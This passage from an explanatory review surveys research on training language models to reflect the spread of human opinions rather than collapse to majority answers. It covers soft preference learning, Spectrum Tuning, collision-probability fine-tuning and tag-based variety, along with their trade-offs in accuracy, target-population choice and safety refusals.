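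They tested societal viewpoints with 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire on economic and social issues. The models wrote 32 replies to each statement, and GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). At an α/β of 2, the replies to a typical statement were more spread out than after standard training. A standard model at a temperature of 1.4 reached about the same spread, but its sample replies turn into fragments of code and foreign words. GPT-4o-mini still rated this text, scoring one largely unreadable reply "strongly agree", so some of the spread at high temperature is probably spurious.

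Slocum and colleagues measured only how much the replies varied and did not compare them with any population's opinions. The standard deviation they report does not show which side gained support. The raters had judged ordinary chat, so the model could not have learned from their preferences how people divide on these statements.

An α/β of 2 is also far from proportional representation. On the street question, the model still gives the broad expansion answer 98.4% of the time. The setting has more effect when raters are almost evenly divided. If 55% of raters prefer one of two answers to which the reference model assigns equal probability, a model with standard training gives that answer 88% of the time, and one trained with an α/β of 2 gives it 73%.

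Slocum and colleagues trained models with ratios of up to 11, but quality declined at the higher settings, so they recommend intermediate ones. They suggest that noisy ratings are one reason for the decline. Raters of the chat data disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably due to carelessness or indifference. Standard training suppresses such errors, much as a majority vote does, while an α near 1 reproduces them because the objective treats a mistaken click the same as a real preference, such as one for car access.

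### Learning from samples of human answers

Another approach skips ratings and trains the model directly on what people answered. The arithmetic then favours matching the population. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. The average training penalty is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.67 when q is 0.6 and 1.85 when q is 0.99, so it heavily penalizes a model that almost always gives the majority's answer and ignores the other 40%.

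*Spectrum Tuning* applies this idea to more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, personal preferences, poems and draws of random numbers. Each training example has three parts:

1. A description states what the answers have in common, for instance that one person gave them all in a survey.
2. Several answers follow in random order, each with its question if there is one.
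3. The model predicts each answer in turn, and training penalises it only for errors in the answers.

When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so its best prediction spreads probability over all the answers that fit. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to infer what this person or source is like. The training therefore aims at both distributional and steerable pluralism.

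The researchers trained three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets held out of training. They compared each model's answer probabilities with the target distribution. In 21 comparisons with the base models, the trained models were closer to the target in ten, equally close in ten and further away in one. The trained models also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models.

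Two of the test sets contain opinions on contested questions. The table shows the divergence for Google's Gemma 3 12B. A divergence of 0 means the distributions are identical.

| Test set | Base model | Usual post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions from many countries | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Views on political questions | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |

The gain over the usual post-training is large on both, but the base model was already about as close on the political questions. There, the method mainly makes the model follow the request. The trade-off is weaker performance as an assistant. On standard tests of ability, the trained models did about as well as the base models and generally worse than the ordinary assistants. In a trial with chat requests, they often ignored instructions such as "in five words". The researchers think that good single answers and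 faithful distributions may conflict so much that each needs its own model.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, asked whether fine-tuning itself pushes models towards uniform answers. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same question are identical, which they call the collision probability:

C = sum of p² over all possible answers

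For a public that divides 60/30/10, C is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. For a model that divides 90/5/5, it is 0.815. The model's C is 1.77 times the public's, and any ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform. A model that gives each position a third of its answers has a ratio of 0.72, so it is too varied, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion.

They fine-tuned four small models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, on answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt gave a demographic group, a question and the answer options. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was already close to 1. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, every model had a ratio within 10% of 1 on every survey.

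Before training, none of the models gave survey answers that were clearly more varied than people's. On coding problems, however, the Qwen models' solutions were more varied than people's, while the Gemma models' were less varied. Training on human solutions moved both families towards the human level of variation.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give different answers from people. If it reversed the 60/30/10 split to 10/30/60, its ratio would still be exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured the share of answers that would have to change to match people's. Before training, the median share was at least 32% for every model and survey, including the model with a nearly perfect ratio. After training on all the data, it was between 6% and 11%, so the training corrected which answers the models gave as well as how far they spread.

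Training on a small dataset can make a model worse. On the General Social Survey, the ratio for the model that began at 0.99 rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered. A developer with a few hundred answers from a minority community could therefore make a model's answers more uniform while trying to represent that community.

More data also helps only if the answers in it are varied. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that a model's stories became less varied as they trained it on more ordinary instruction data. As in the survey results, the variety of the model's answers moved towards that of its training answers. In a controlled test, they trained models on equally large sets of stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer.

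### Keeping the variety of the original text

Survey answers can supply variety for a limited set of questions. Springer and colleagues try to preserve the variety that a model learns from its original training text, so that instruction data can be narrow without making the answers narrow. Their method separates what an answer is about from how well the model writes it:

1. Another model labels passages of the original training text with short tags for features such as topic, location and the people mentioned.
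2. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text that follows them.
3. In instruction training, each example consists of a request, tags and an answer. The model learns to write the answer from the tags, but training does not adjust how it predicts the tags.
4. When someone makes a request, the model first draws a set of tags and then writes an answer to fit them.

When asked for a story, a model with ordinary instruction training opened with a girl named Alice who had a heart as vast as the ocean. A model trained with the new method opened with the tags "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein". On a measure of story variety, a base model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56. A model of the same size scored 6.88 after ordinary instruction training and 8.30 after the new method, which therefore avoided about 85% of the loss in variety. Average scores on standard tests of ability were almost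 the same (62.3% against 62.4%).

The method is expensive, even for a developer who already has an assistant, because the tags have to be in the original training text. When the researchers added them only during instruction training, answers varied about as much as usual.

For the street question, a tag might be "position: expansion with exemptions". Springer and colleagues tested stories and open-ended chat, and their tags describe subjects rather than stances, so it is unclear how well stance tags would work. The mix of positions would also reflect the original training text. If people who oppose car-free streets write far more about them online than supporters do, the model's answers would overstate how common opposition is.

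### Choosing the population

Any method that trains a model to match a distribution of opinions needs a target distribution, and the choice of target changes the answers. Suppose 80% of people support a policy in one country and 20% in another. A model that weights the two countries equally should support the policy in half of its answers. If the first country has ten times as many people, a model that weights every person equally should support it in about 75% of its answers. No experiment can show which weighting is right, because the two rest on different ideas of fairness.

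Technical details can determine which population a model is trained to reflect without anyone noticing. Skobelev and colleagues matched the raw survey responses, without the weights that survey organisations use to correct for groups that respond more or less often. In Community Alignment, 2,215 of the 3,603 raters belong to groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so using everyone's comparisons means training on a different population than using only those from the balanced groups.

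Grouping people by demographics may not be the best way to represent their values. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, used people's judgments to write short descriptions of their values, then clustered people with similar values. These clusters predicted people's judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A developer could therefore represent a range of values without asking a model to speak for a race or an age group, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each cluster gets.

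The usual reply is that companies already make the same choice less openly in ordinary training, when they hire certain raters and pool their judgments. Publishing the target at least lets people object to it. This is a good argument for publishing the target, but it does not show that answers should match public opinion. A company could instead have a general assistant set out the main views in every reply, and use distribution matching only for simulated surveys and other tasks that need a realistic spread of answers.

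### Different answers by chance

If a model matches a 60/30/10 split perfectly, two people who ask it the same question will get different positions 54% of the time (one minus the 46% chance that their answers match). The difference comes from random sampling rather than anything either person did. A resident who happens to get the case for present access may take it for the model's considered judgment and would have no reason to ask again.

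Defenders of varied answers can reply that a uniform model is worse for society as a whole, because it gives everyone the majority's case. Varied answers at least give people different arguments to bring to a discussion. That benefit depends on people talking to one another, and none of these training studies tested it with readers.

If a model reported how opinion is divided, chance would not determine which view a reader sees. Tests by Jang and colleagues suggest that models are better at this than at sampling. A model could say that most residents favour broad expansion and that a substantial minority wants exemptions, and explain why each group holds its view. Everyone would get similar answers, but each reader would see the disagreement.

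### False and harmful answers

Methods that protect minority views can also bring back refuted claims. If the 10% in the street example held a refuted claim, soft preference learning with an α of 1 would raise its share of answers from almost zero to nearly 9%. If a survey included questions of fact, training on its responses would also teach a model popular misconceptions.

Soft preference learning had mixed effects on accuracy. On easy school mathematics problems, the standard model solved 34.2% on the first attempt, while a model with an α/β of only 1.1 solved 24.3%. On hard problems with 128 attempts each, the more varied model solved 58.3% and the standard model solved 48.8%. Variety helps when something can check the attempts and pick out a correct one, but someone who asks a factual question once has no such check. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common misconceptions, the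 method kept accuracy about the same and made the models less overconfident.

One reply is to let developers switch variety off. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to answer in six numbered roles, using prompts such as "You are role 3". During training, an answer is rewarded for differing from the most similar answer by another role, but only if its quality score is high enough. For each request, the threshold is the lowest score among five answers by the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their average and highest scores. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Without a role number it answers normally, so a developer could use the roles for contested questions and omit them for factual ones.

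The developer would still have to decide which questions are contested. The quality threshold may also work against rare views, since the automated evaluators in the essay study preferred common arguments. Embedding distance, the measure of difference, is poorly suited to comparing stances. The experiments covered scientific ideas, creative writing and open-ended chat, where these weaknesses matter less than they would for opinions.

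A method that brings back unlikely answers might also weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, because post-training teaches those refusals partly by making harmful answers very unlikely. *Spectrum Tuning* leaves open whether companies can offer models that match distributions well and still keep their safety constraints. A developer could leave dangerous requests out of this training, but should still measure refusals before and after, as researchers did when testing verbalized sampling.

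### Transfer to new questions

Matching a survey is of limited use if the model learns only that survey. Skobelev and colleagues checked their results against respondents they kept out of training. The median ratios stayed close to 1, at 1.03 to 1.08, though some of these comparisons used only a handful of respondents per group. Because the checks reused questions from training, a model could pass them by memorising how each group divides on those questions.

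*Spectrum Tuning* provides stronger evidence, because its test questions came from separate sources. Soft preference learning was also tested on a different subject, with training on general chat and a test on political questions, but this showed only that greater spread carried over. Skobelev and colleagues mention a study by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which fine-tuning one model on 1,000 survey records made its answers to other surveys more realistic. Some transfer therefore seems possible, at least for multiple-choice questions.

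Written answers are harder. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between a model's collision probability and the population's is at most the square root of the KL divergence between their answers:

|C(model) − C(population)| ≤ √KL

The divergence of a written answer adds up over its tokens. If the average is 0.01 per token, the limit for a one-token answer is 0.1, which is informative. For a 300-token answer, the total is 3 and the limit is 1.7, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A model can be very close to human text at each token and still be far too uniform in the positions it takes.

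*Spectrum Tuning* tests models on opinions that people wrote about political questions, with a few examples in the prompt. The trained version of Gemma gave these opinions about the same probability as the base model did (a penalty of 930 against 928, where lower is better) and a clearly higher probability than the ordinary assistant did (1,070). The test doesn't measure how often each view would appear in the model's own answers.
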